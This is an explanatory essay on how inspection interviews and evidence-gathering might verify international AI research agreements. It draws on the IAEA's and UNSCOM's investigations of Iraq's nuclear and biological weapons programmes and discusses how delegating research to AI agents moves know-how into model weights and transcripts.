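# Interviewing scientists and inspecting sites when AI systems hold the research know-how

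## What inspectors ask scientists, and where research know-how is kept

In an inspection interview, inspectors question a programme's staff to find out whether a government or company is keeping an agreement. Arms inspectors relied on interviews most heavily in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, where they had to reconstruct weapons programmes that the government had hidden and, in part, secretly destroyed. Some researchers now propose interviews for international agreements on artificial intelligence too. Such an agreement might ban certain AI research or place it under monitoring ("restricted research"), and inspectors would want to ask AI scientists what they have been doing. But AI scientists increasingly hand their experiments to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as code and the web. A scientist who set the goal and read the result may be unable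 to explain what happened in between.

### How inspectors check an agreement

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. It usually starts from a declaration, the party's formal account of its relevant sites, materials and activities, which inspectors then test. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that declarations are useful even when a state is dishonest, because a state that must declare details has to tell detailed lies, which are easier to catch. An inspector needs to know about many bases to refute a national total of missiles, but one visit may be enough to refute the number declared for a single base. Similarly, Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral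 barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

Routine inspections take place at declared sites. The IAEA typically visits declared nuclear sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material there, and tries to visit often enough to notice a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon. Routine inspections did not cover the secret sites where Iraq pursued nuclear weapons, so governments pushed for wider powers of access. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a violation, whether or not the state declared that site.

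*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence gathering as ways to learn about violations from people. An employee may reveal a violation unintentionally in an interview, while a whistleblower does so deliberately. An intelligence agency can recruit a source or intercept messages without the cooperation of the inspected state, which interviews nearly always need. All three methods exploit the difficulty of keeping a large group of people quiet, but whistleblowing fails when the insiders are few and loyal, and interviews fail when the insiders can agree on a lie and tell it well.

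Governments can help scientists tell a cover story convincingly. One way is to have an official, called a minder, sit in on the interview and report what the scientist says. Inspectors therefore seldom base a finding on an answer alone. They seek corroboration by checking testimony against other testimony, documents and physical evidence.

### The two bodies that inspected Iraq

The inspectors in Iraq got their authority from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. It required Iraq to accept the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the related research, development and manufacturing facilities. Iraq also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand over any material that could be used in them. It had fifteen days to declare the locations,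 amounts and types of all these items.

The Council assigned a new United Nations Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA to check its nuclear programme. The IAEA formed an Action Team for the job. UNSCOM could designate sites that Iraq had not declared, both for its own inspectors and for the IAEA's.

The report circulated in UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) lists interviews as one of several methods, alongside the analysis of declarations, site inspections, the study of Iraqi documents and requests for information from other governments. The original plan left little room for investigation. Iraq would disclose its weapons, UNSCOM would verify the disclosures, and the weapons would then be eliminated. Many of the people involved expected to finish within about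 a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM and inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003. But Iraq concealed some items and destroyed others, along with the paperwork, without supervision, so the inspectors turned from checking declarations to investigation and forensics.

Iraq's account of its work on the nerve agent VX shows how far a declaration could be from the truth. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had found evidence of much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes (UNMOVIC, *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, 2005).

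### Five questions

What an inspector may want to learn from a weapons scientist comes down to five questions:

1. Did the work happen?
2. Who ordered it, and why?
3. Who and what took part?
4. How was it done?
5. What remains?

This is a simplification, but it is close to what inspectors in Iraq wanted to learn. UNMOVIC (2003) said its study of the Iraqi programmes covered their origins, organisation and funding, the signs of each stage of development, the background of key personnel, and how much Iraq could do alone or with outside help. These questions are worth keeping separate because they require different witnesses.

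Witnesses often need no technical understanding to establish that work happened. Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant, and it kept moving them between sites around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. A driver or a gate guard could have described those containers without knowing any chemistry, though it would have taken a chemist or an inspection to establish what the glassware was for. Much the same is true of who and what took part, because payroll clerks and purchasing officers deal with names, suppliers and buildings as much as scientists do.

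Who ordered the work and why is a question about authority, so the best witnesses are managers and officials, even though some may have no scientific training. A bench scientist may know only what the head of the laboratory asked for, and may have heard an innocent reason for the work.

Asking how the work was done requires a witness who understands the process and an interviewer who understands it well enough to notice when the method described could not have worked. Inspectors need the answer because the method indicates how far a programme got and how quickly it could restart. An inspector who knows only that a laboratory studied VX cannot tell whether it had only a few failed syntheses or had laid the groundwork for a factory.

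Working out what weapons remain is partly arithmetic. In July 1998 an UNSCOM team found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical munitions during the 1980s. Its figures implied that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, which made the count of what should have been left in 1991 unreliable. Seeing that problem takes only subtraction, but the question can turn technical without warning. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and argued that they did not need to be accounted for because the agent would have degraded long ago. UNSCOM could check that claim with chemistry, and when it sampled a dozen mustard shells recovered at a former storage site, the agent was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

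Weapons and equipment are also the easier part of what remains. The same report acknowledges that many of Iraq's obligations to disclose its research and know-how were still unresolved after more than seven years. When UNSCOM set its priorities in June 1998, it concentrated on missing weapons and set aside the full verification of research. That was sensible for a commission whose task was to get rid of weapons, but under an agreement that restricted research itself, the same choice would set aside the main thing to be verified.

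### Why the scientist knew more than the papers

A 1995 article on nuclear weapons design by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), offers one reason why inspectors need the scientists even if they can get the documents. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, from tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and cannot fully put into words. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach someone else to do it.

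They claim that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could, in a sense, uninvent the bomb. If designers stopped working for about two generations and trained no successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old diagrams.

Some of the evidence is historical. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and a similar number of younger ones might solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the original had taken, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs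 had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. However, much of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, which weakens the Soviet case as evidence.

The other evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had enormous computer simulations but still insisted that their work depended on judgment, a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust and which small changes would matter. One had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and had given up. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

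As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, these designers had a reason to describe their skills as irreplaceable. Their profession was under threat, and some of their testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. A more modest version of their claim still holds. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. Iran's centrifuge programme had this kind of trouble. Its engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but many of their centrifuges broke apart, and it took them some time to find out why. Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) attributes the failures to technicians assembling the parts with bare hands, which left enough sweat and skin to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 times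 a minute or more.

Details like the gloves make a scientist valuable as a witness. Documents tend to describe how a process should run, while the person who ran it remembers the broken machines, the weeks lost and the fix. An official who has memorised a cover story will struggle to invent such details on the spot, at least when the interviewer has done similar work. The interviewer collects traces of tacit knowledge, but the knowledge itself mostly stays with the witness, who by definition cannot recite it.

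This kind of expertise also had limits. One weapons designer said that a simulation would sometimes predict an explosion correctly, but "you didn't know why it gave you the right answer". Well before they had AI agents, scientists were relying on machines they only partly understood, but they still chose the approximations, ran the tests and argued over the results themselves.

### People, weights and records

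In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi could draw a fairly clean line between explicit knowledge, which was kept in files, and tacit knowledge, which people carried. They called tacit knowledge a major barrier to capturing human knowledge in intelligent machines. Dennis describes one way around the barrier, which is to build a skill into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

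A capable AI model can find the fault in a failing experiment or pick a promising next one, although nobody has written down the rules by which it does so. That looks a lot like tacit knowledge, but it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what the model can do. Weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, so the skill no longer has to pass from master to apprentice over ten years.

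In delegated research, where a person sets the goal and AI agents design, run or interpret the experiments, inspectors can look for know-how in three places. People have their own skills and remember what they asked for and approved. The agents' model weights hold general research skill. Records show what happened in a particular case, and include the code, the saved models that the experiments produced, and the transcripts. A transcript is the stored record of one agent run, with its instructions, written reasoning, actions and results.

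The difference between weights and records is easy to miss because human scientists acquire skill and memory together. Someone who spends a year on an experiment gets better at the work and also remembers doing it. A model's developer normally fixes its weights in training, before the run begins, and the run does not change them. During the run, the model works from a growing text that contains its instructions and everything it has done so far. When the run ends, the operator's system either stores or discards that text. A fresh copy of the model might well be able to repeat the experiment, but it would contain no record that the experiment had taken place.

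A developer may later train a model on old transcripts, which can put some of their content into the weights. Some agents keep notes from one run to the next, but those notes are files too and belong with the records.

Baker and colleagues mention this forgetfulness as an advantage, because an AI auditor could examine a company's secret code and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. A violator could also exploit it by deleting the transcripts of delegated research, which may leave no person or AI able to say how the work was done. In Iraq, UNSCOM considered documents the best hope of getting the full picture, and Iraq kept answering, often falsely, that they no longer existed. Where the documents really were gone, there was usually still a scientist to question. If a laboratory keeps its AI transcripts, inspectors could have a step-by-step account of the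 research, including failed attempts, which nobody in Iraq ever handed over.

Delegation therefore affects some of the five questions more than others. A person normally still sets the goal, so inspectors would still ask people who ordered the work and why. Baker and colleagues expect automation to leave fewer witnesses, though they think leaders and data centre staff may remain, and such staff can still help to establish that work took place. The biggest change is in finding out how the work was done, where inspectors would rely less on people and more on records. What remains after the work now includes the model's weights. A laboratory could dismiss its researchers and delete every transcript, and one surviving copy of the model would still hold much of the skill needed to repeat the work.

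## Iraq's nuclear programme: how the IAEA rebuilt its history, 1991 to 1998

On 18 April 1991 Iraq told the IAEA that it had no nuclear weapons and no materials, equipment or facilities for making them. In fact it had spent about a decade on a secret programme and had hoped to have its first bomb that year. The IAEA's Action Team needed more than six years and over 5,000 person-days of inspection to work out what the programme had consisted of. Its main findings are in the IAEA's 1997 report to the Security Council, *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (S/1997/779).

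Much of the programme was about enrichment. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Iraq made serious progress with two methods. In electromagnetic separation, machines called calutrons send charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms a little more sharply, so collectors can catch them separately. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall.

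The physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar ran the secret programme. Its main branch, code-named Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3), worked on electromagnetic separation and weapon design. The centrifuge engineers had their own managers, budget and files.

### The magnets on the trucks

Before the first inspection, Iraq buried most of its electromagnetic enrichment equipment, then dug it up and moved it between sites by truck. In May 1991 inspectors visited Tarmiya, a plant near Baghdad with huge halls and a very large electricity supply, and thought it was a chemical works. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Demetrius Perricos, who ran the team's early operations, recalls showing the inspectors' photographs to a veteran of Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium for its first atomic bomb. The veteran sorted them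 into two piles. He said the large halls would enrich uranium to about 5 per cent and the smaller ones would enrich it further, because Oak Ridge had done it that way. The United States had given up electromagnetic enrichment decades earlier, and few younger specialists would have recognised it.

In June a second team traced the missing equipment to military camps, but Iraqi guards repeatedly refused to let the inspectors in. At one camp a convoy left by the back entrance while guards held the inspectors at the front gate. Some of the inspectors drove after the trucks and took photographs while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. One half-covered truck was carrying a huge circular magnet for a calutron.

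After a high-level UN and IAEA mission to Baghdad, Iraq submitted a much fuller declaration on 7 July. Jaffar himself met the third inspection team. Rich Hooper, one of the inspectors, remembers him promising to tell them everything. The Iraqis now explained that Tarmiya had separate areas for the two stages of enrichment, as the man from Oak Ridge had worked out from the photographs. In the new declaration, Iraq admitted the part of the programme that it could no longer deny, but it still hid where it had developed its centrifuges and the real purpose of Al-Atheer, the site where it planned to design and build the weapon.

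### Six hours with the documents

That summer Iraqi officials were moving their most incriminating papers from building to building to hide them from inspectors. A source inside Iraq leaked two of the temporary locations, and the tip reached the Action Team while the papers were still there.

Kelley, who later served as one of the team's deputy leaders, describes the two raids that followed in September 1991 as highly confrontational and dangerous (*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, 2023). The inspectors, about nine in ten of them American, entered the first building before dawn and had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take. On 23 September Iraqi officials seized most of the papers back and held them for about six hours. They later admitted using the time to catalogue the reports and remove everything from the weapon design group. The next day the inspectors raided a second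 building and refused to hand over what they found. Iraqi forces kept them in the car park for several days before letting them leave with the documents.

But an Arabic-speaking inspector had recognised two progress reports on the weapons work, and the team quickly smuggled them out of the country. Until then Iraq had denied doing any work on weapon design. In mid-October it conceded that its scientists had studied the subject, and on 21 October it admitted that it had built Al-Atheer partly for that work, according to an IAEA report excerpted on the Federation of American Scientists page *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Iraq later went back to calling Al-Atheer a materials centre, and acknowledged the site's real purpose only in 1995, three years after the IAEA had blown up the main buildings.

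The seized papers gave the inspectors a detailed view of PC-3 but contained nothing on centrifuges. Iraq said the centrifuge group had stored its files elsewhere and destroyed them during the same September inspection. So for the next four years, the inspectors had to investigate the centrifuge programme mainly through equipment, suppliers and people.

### Spokesmen and specialists

The people Iraq offered for interview had often not done the work themselves. Jacques Baute, a French weapons expert who later led the IAEA's Iraq office, calls them "spokespersons" in *Timeline Iraq* (2004). They had learned a briefing without understanding the subject. Their mistakes caused trouble for both sides, because the inspectors had to tell errors apart from lies. Hooper remembers a decent man, assigned to answer questions on centrifuges, who began to sweat whenever he reached the official line. The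 inspectors would tease him and tell him to put his notes away.

The right witness could save a lot of time. In 1991 the team had a drawing of the Iraqi centrifuge that baffled some of the world's leading enrichment experts, because it seemed to fall between the designs they knew. Iraq took two years to produce the engineer who understood it, and he explained it in five minutes. Hooper thinks that with access to the right people from the start, the centrifuge investigation would have taken about four months instead of four years. This is an inspector's guess made long afterwards, but Baute agreed.

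Access improved after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages, including centrifuge records (United Nations, 1995). Inspectors could now go through a report with the people who had worked on it. Baute found that this exposed errors in both the testimony and the reports. Iraqi managers had written, as managers often do, that everything was under control and progressing well. When inspectors talked to the staff, it was clear that some had not understood what they were doing and that the work had gone worse than reported. The inspectors then had to decide whether a disappointing result was a real failure or a cover for a success.

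Baute describes two Iraqi teams that should have worked together but both said they had not. The inspectors found this hard to believe and kept asking. Eventually they questioned both teams at the same table, and the members so obviously hated each other that Baute accepted the story. He was relying on behaviour that the teams could in principle have faked, but no document was likely to settle the point.

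Inspectors routinely asked a specialist why the programme had done something in a particular way, compared the answer with other evidence, and then returned with whatever did not fit. Asking for reasons is useful because the answers commit the witness to other facts. In 1994, for example, a tip from a government led the inspectors to ask about lasers. After several interviews and site visits, Iraq admitted that it had tried to separate uranium with lasers from 1981 to 1987, without success. The visiting experts found the account plausible but were surprised that the Iraqis had never tried vaporising uranium metal, a relatively simple approach. The IAEA recorded this alongside its conclusion.

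Purchase records were a particularly good check because many of them were held outside Iraq. Inspectors wrote down the model and serial number of each relevant machine they found. The IAEA then asked the manufacturer, through its government, what else it had sold to Iraq. If the company reported five machines and the inspectors had seen one, they went back and asked for the other four.

Equipment was a less reliable check than it should have been, partly because the inspectors, expecting the mission to end soon, hurried in 1991 to destroy what they found. Kelley regrets that they broke up carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors before anyone had studied how the designs had evolved. When inspectors later asked about such an item, the Iraqis took advantage by answering that the Action Team had destroyed it and ought to know what it was. The Iraqis also adopted the building numbers on the inspectors'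 American maps and refused to say how these matched Iraq's own numbering, which made it hard to connect what a witness said with the Iraqi documents.

The interviews were usually polite. Minders sat in, so Baute and his colleagues tried to learn which answers the government had told a witness to give. Baute never told anyone they were lying, because he considered them to be on duty.

### One question followed through

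The IAEA's handling of Iraq's more advanced centrifuges illustrates its full procedure. A longer centrifuge separates more uranium, but it has to pass through speeds at which it bends and may shake itself apart. One solution is to join several short cylinders with flexible sections. Iraq had built and tested a simpler, single-cylinder centrifuge that stays below those speeds.

In autumn 1995 Iraqi officials withdrew the stories they had invented to protect a foreign source. They admitted receiving a large amount of centrifuge data and many drawings, some for multi-cylinder machines. The inspectors now needed to know how far Iraq had got with these, because a country that had mastered them could restart its programme from a much stronger position.

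The IAEA pursued the question in Baghdad in July 1997. The Iraqis said that all their resources had gone into the single-cylinder machine, and that a few people had worked on longer ones in their spare time and achieved little. The IAEA asked why, if this work was only a sideline, the engineers had favoured a machine with many cylinders over an easier one with two. The Iraqis replied that they had more technical information about the harder design, which was consistent with the drawings they had admitted receiving.

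Iraq's alterations to its centrifuge sites at Al Furat and Rashdiya were harder to explain, because they could suggest plans for multi-cylinder machines. The Iraqis said they had planned the alterations very far ahead, and that nobody had seriously expected to run such machines soon.

In October the IAEA accepted Iraq's account of the single-cylinder machine, which fitted the resources and timetable in the available documents and the state of the buildings. It left open Iraq's claim to have done only limited exploratory work on the multi-cylinder machine. There were few documents on that machine, and Iraq had clearly meant to use the drawings. The agency concluded that it could not verify the claim without questioning the foreign source.

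It was sensible to stop there. Work done in spare time needs no budget and few purchases, so it leaves little to check a witness's account against. Everyone the inspectors had questioned about it also answered to the Iraqi government, unlike the foreign supplier, who had different reasons to lie.

### Answers that went only as far as the evidence

By 1997 the Action Team had noticed that Iraq tended to fit its answers to what it thought the inspectors already knew. The team's leader described the problem to the Security Council that November, in notes attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (1997).

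In one case, Iraqi officials first said that the Mukhabarat, Iraq's intelligence service, had played no part in secret purchases for the nuclear programme. The inspectors then produced Iraqi documents showing that it had. The officials promised to look into the matter, and later said that the Mukhabarat's role had been so small that they had forgotten it. They said its front company had signed about thirty contracts, of which only seven had gone through.

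The same intelligence files mentioned foreigners who had offered to help Iraq with nuclear weapons, so the inspectors asked for a list of all significant offers. In 1996 the vice-chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission said he kept a file of them and would share it. Over the following months the person responsible for the file was on holiday, then on sick leave, and by July 1997 someone had destroyed the file for no apparent reason. Iraq asked the inspectors to raise specific cases instead. The inspectors eventually gave an Iraqi minister one letter as a sample of what they had, which probably helped them get an answer but also gave Iraq some idea of how much they knew.

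Gudrun Harrer, whose book *Dismantling the Iraqi Nuclear Programme* draws on the Action Team's archive, suggests a reason for this behaviour in a passage reproduced in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020). If Iraq admitted to a machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would ask what else it had failed to declare. Late admissions were therefore risky even when Iraq no longer had a programme to protect. Years of partial admissions also gave inspectors little reason to believe Iraq when it said that nothing was left.

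Jaffar was helpful on technical matters but less so on questions about who was in charge. In May 1997 the Iraqis mentioned a government committee, set up in June 1991, whose tasks included limiting the effects of Iraq's violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the Action Team's leader asked what the committee did, Jaffar said he would need permission to answer, because its chairman was the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Iraq then said that the committee had never existed. The IAEA was reluctant to drop the matter, since such a committee might still be directing the concealment.

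Any member of the committee could have described it, but the government had more reason to protect its decisions than to hide the workings of a centrifuge that the inspectors had already destroyed. Saying who gave the orders may be one of the most dangerous things a witness can do, even though that may be the easiest thing for them to know.

### A technically coherent picture

The Security Council had demanded a "full, final and complete" declaration. Baute considers this technically impossible because nobody can know every detail of such a large programme, and most details would not matter. In October 1997 the IAEA instead reported that its investigations had produced a "technically coherent picture" of what Iraq had done.

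For the agency, the parts of the history had to fit together and fit the evidence. The progress that Iraq claimed on a machine had to be plausible given the people, money, equipment and time put into it. The stages of the programme also had to make sense together. For example, the Iraqis said that they had been expanding their centrifuge work quickly without giving the same priority to producing the uranium gas that the centrifuges would need. Such a mismatch may come from poor planning or may point to a hidden plant, so it is worth another round of questions. Finally, the IAEA compared its own version with Iraq's declaration and found no significant contradictions.

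On this basis the IAEA concluded that there was no sign that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-grade material. It also saw no sign that Iraq still had the physical means to produce useful amounts. It judged that Iraq had been at or close to success in some areas, including electromagnetic enrichment and the explosive package for a bomb, but it had no document showing how far the weapon design had got when the work stopped.

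A coherent account is stronger evidence when its sources are independent, and many of the sources here were not. Iraq had written the documents and briefed the witnesses. It supplied letters that strongly supported its account of the explosive work, and the IAEA accepted them with the proviso "if they are authentic". In 1995 Iraq led inspectors to a large store of papers at a farm that it said belonged to Hussein Kamel's family. Two years later the Action Team was still asking whether these were everything Iraq had kept, or a collection of unwanted duplicates that let it hold back something better. Supplier records, radiation surveys and surface wipe samples were stronger evidence because Iraq did not control what they would show.

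Inspectors can miss things even when independent evidence gives them a coherent picture. A large hidden plant may leave uranium, electricity or staff unaccounted for, but a duplicate facility, or an experiment on which nothing else depends, may leave no such gap. The IAEA thought hidden facilities unlikely but would not rule them out. It also said it could give no firm assurance about small items such as centrifuge parts or copies of weapons documents. Some uncertainty was inevitable, and the Security Council had to make a political judgment about how much to accept.

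The agency added that its continuing monitoring of Iraq was not guaranteed to detect weapons studies done on computers. An agreement restricting AI research would have to deal mostly with work done on computers.

### What the interviews missed

Inspectors usually began with a photograph, a document, a sample or a tip, and used interviews to find out what it meant. Interviews seldom uncovered a hidden part of the programme by themselves, but there were exceptions. Kelley notes that Iraq accidentally revealed the Al Furat centrifuge site, which Western intelligence had not known about. After high-level talks in 1993, Iraq also agreed to identify foreign sources of help for its centrifuges, which helped the IAEA trace 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges. Documents and objects did more than testimony to establish that the work had happened, while testimony contributed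 most to the history of how it had gone, including the failures and rivalries that official reports left out.

Neither kind of evidence revealed the crash programme. In August 1990, the month it invaded Kuwait, Iraq made a plan to build a bomb without waiting for its enrichment plants. It would divert fuel from its research reactors, which the IAEA was already inspecting regularly, and extract the highly enriched uranium. By January 1991 Iraq was ready to start the extraction, but the Gulf War began and bombing destroyed the laboratory equipped to process the fuel.

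When inspectors arrived that spring, they found the fuel and accounted for all of it, and by February 1994 the IAEA had removed it from the country. But for four years the inspectors had no idea what Iraq had planned to do with it. No fuel was missing, so they had no discrepancy to ask witnesses about, and no Iraqi official volunteered the plan. Iraq disclosed it only in August 1995, when it expected Hussein Kamel to do so first.

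Mahdi Obeidi headed Iraq's centrifuge programme, and exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes him meeting a German supplier in early 1988. In the early 1990s he buried a set of centrifuge documents and sample components in the garden of his house in Baghdad. Iraq had told the IAEA that the centrifuge files no longer existed. It handed over many centrifuge papers in 1995, but Obeidi kept his set buried until 2003, when he gave it to American officials after the invasion.

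The hidden papers and parts would have saved Iraq time if it had tried to restart its centrifuge programme, but they did not mean that it had. Better questions about the programme's history would probably not have exposed them, because Obeidi could have described every centrifuge accurately, in full agreement with his colleagues and the suppliers' records, without mentioning what was hidden in his garden. In a 1998 report excerpted by FAS, the IAEA had already said it was prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and specimens of important components, and noted that the country still had the experienced people who had worked on the programme.

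## Iraq's biological programme: how UNSCOM broke the cover story, 1991 to 1998

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. But according to the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led body that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, Iraq had filled munitions with anthrax bacteria, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It took UNSCOM until July 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents, and until August to get it to admit to the weapons.

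A biological programme leaves fewer traces than a nuclear one, for which the IAEA could look for halls full of magnets. Jonathan Tucker, who inspected Iraq for UNSCOM in 1995, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that a militarily useful stock of chemical weapons weighs several tonnes, while a biological one may weigh only kilograms. The equipment is also ambiguous, because the same tanks can grow yeast, vaccines or anthrax. UNSCOM's biological inspectors therefore had to pay close attention to what people told them the equipment was for.

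### A story written for the first inspectors

In July 1991 Iraq gave UNSCOM a list of ten sites with biological equipment, mostly fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes. One site was Al Hakam, a large complex in the desert about an hour south-west of Baghdad. The first biological inspection team arrived in August and met Rihab Taha, who had studied plant toxins in Britain and ran much of the weapons work. David Huxsoll, who led a later biological inspection that year, recalled her in Deseret News as unassuming. The newspaper reports that she was nervous enough to ask an inspector what he thought of her work.

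Taha was nervous, but she had prepared. Smithson reports in *Germ Gambits*, a history based on interviews with former inspectors, that Taha later admitted rewriting by hand the research papers she gave the team. She had looked for words that could describe either defensive or offensive work. Iraq also handed over a collection of disease-causing microbes, because it expected UNSCOM to find out what Iraq had ordered from a well-known American supplier. A few of the vials were already open, and Iraq adjusted its declaration to account for them.

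Iraq may not have expected so many questions about its past. A former senior UNSCOM official told Smithson that none of the main precedents, including the IAEA's inspections and the draft treaty on chemical weapons, involved asking governments how they had developed their weapons. Counting fermenters would have tested very little of Taha's story. But the story also committed Iraq to claims about a civilian industry, and inspectors could ask about those for as long as they liked.

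### Asking about chicken feed

Iraq said that Al Hakam produced a bacterial pesticide and single-cell protein, a chicken-feed supplement made by growing microbes. Taha told inspectors the country needed "fat chickens and lots of eggs".

The inspectors asked Al Hakam's staff, who claimed to make chicken feed, to describe their civilian work in detail, and treated failure to do so as a sign that the story was false. Scientists with something to hide can refuse to discuss anthrax or deny ever working on it, but it is much harder for them to refuse to discuss the work they claim to do for a living. The method needs interviewers who know how the civilian industry works. Richard Spertzel, who came to head UNSCOM's biological team, knew that Al Hakam's fermenters were too small for producing single-cell protein. They held a few thousand litres, and most producers would consider anything under 100,000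 far too small.

The pesticide had similar problems. It contained a bacterium that kills insects with toxin crystals, but an electron microscope showed no crystals in the sample. Its particles were also fine enough to drift a long way on the wind, which suits a weapon better than a pesticide. The inspectors concluded that Al Hakam was using the pesticide line to practise techniques for anthrax. The factory's monthly records, which UNSCOM required for monitoring, also contained errors, and one inspector found the science embarrassing because even the arithmetic was wrong.

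Former inspectors told the Monitor that some of the scientists could not explain the details of their own supposedly legitimate jobs. Others changed their stories halfway through an interview, one of them after ducking under the table several times. The interviews took place in Baghdad hotels with a minder always present, and Spertzel recalls minders using eye contact, gestures and coughs to stop people from saying too much. Taha smashed a chair after one session. In another, she began to cry as an inspector listed the agents she had worked on. General Amir Rashid, who was Iraq's chief contact with the inspectors and, as they learned soon afterwards, Taha's husband, stepped in and called the inspector a bad scientist.

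Police normally escorted the inspectors. Smithson's interviewees learned to expect obstruction when intelligence officers came instead, because those officers knew the history of the weapons programme. Iraq also bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and graded them from A for sympathetic to C for hostile. During one interview, Hamish Killip, a British inspector, surprised the Iraqis by casually taking a part from one of their biological delivery systems out of a bag, putting it on the table and asking them to tell him more about it.

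All this made many inspectors suspicious, but it was not conclusive. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, summarises an April 1994 UNSCOM inspection report that wrongly concluded Iraq could not use Al Hakam to produce biological weapons because the site lacked the containment needed to keep dangerous microbes from escaping. The report added that, apart from technical omissions, UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities.

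French and Russian inspectors were still making the argument about containment in early 1995. Tucker thought Iraq had deliberately left out the safety equipment, putting its workers at risk, to make the factory look innocent. Export records then showed that Iraq had ordered a powerful ventilator of the kind the French and Russians had in mind. The order did not show where the ventilator was meant to go, so UNSCOM used a series of interviews to connect the project code names and established that Iraq had bought it for Al Hakam but never installed it.

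The sceptics reasoned much like the inspectors who asked about chicken feed. Both groups had an idea of what a real factory of a certain kind should look like, and noticed what was missing. Spertzel was right about feed factories, but the sceptics misjudged what a weapons factory would look like because they assumed that Iraq would not knowingly endanger its own staff.

### Twenty tonnes of growth medium

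UNSCOM got a stronger argument from Iraq's suppliers. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, asked governments for records of relevant exports. The former inspector Scott Ritter said in an oral history interview (Ritter and Sutterlin, 1998) that UNSCOM's specialists also built up private contacts inside governments, and that the information went to very few people in New York.

The records included large purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which microbes multiply. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes before 1991 and that inspectors found 22 tonnes unused at several sites. Iraq said that hospitals had used the missing 20 tonnes in diagnostic tests. But hospitals use growth medium in small quantities, and much of what Iraq had bought was the wrong type for diagnosis.

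Iraq's leaders knew how weak this answer was. On 2 May 1995 Saddam Hussein met his senior colleagues to discuss the inspections. The Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with the Revolutionary Council* (1995) is a translated transcript of a recording of that meeting. It does not name the speakers, but the others address the main one as Comrade Tariq, almost certainly Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. Aziz said that "we did actually produce biological weapons", that the growth medium was for that purpose, and that UNSCOM's conclusion was correct.

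Aziz then set out the inspectors' case against his own government. He said the health ministry might use 200 kilograms of growth medium in a year, while Iraq had bought 37 tonnes. (His total is lower than UNSCOM's, but the difference hardly matters, because the missing 20 tonnes alone would have lasted a century at that rate.) Iraq had tried to explain the purchase as a mistake, but Aziz saw that the inspectors would not believe such capable people had bought tonnes of medium by accident. The inspectors had watched Iraqis operate complicated machinery and knew that Iraq had built a large military programme with few resources.

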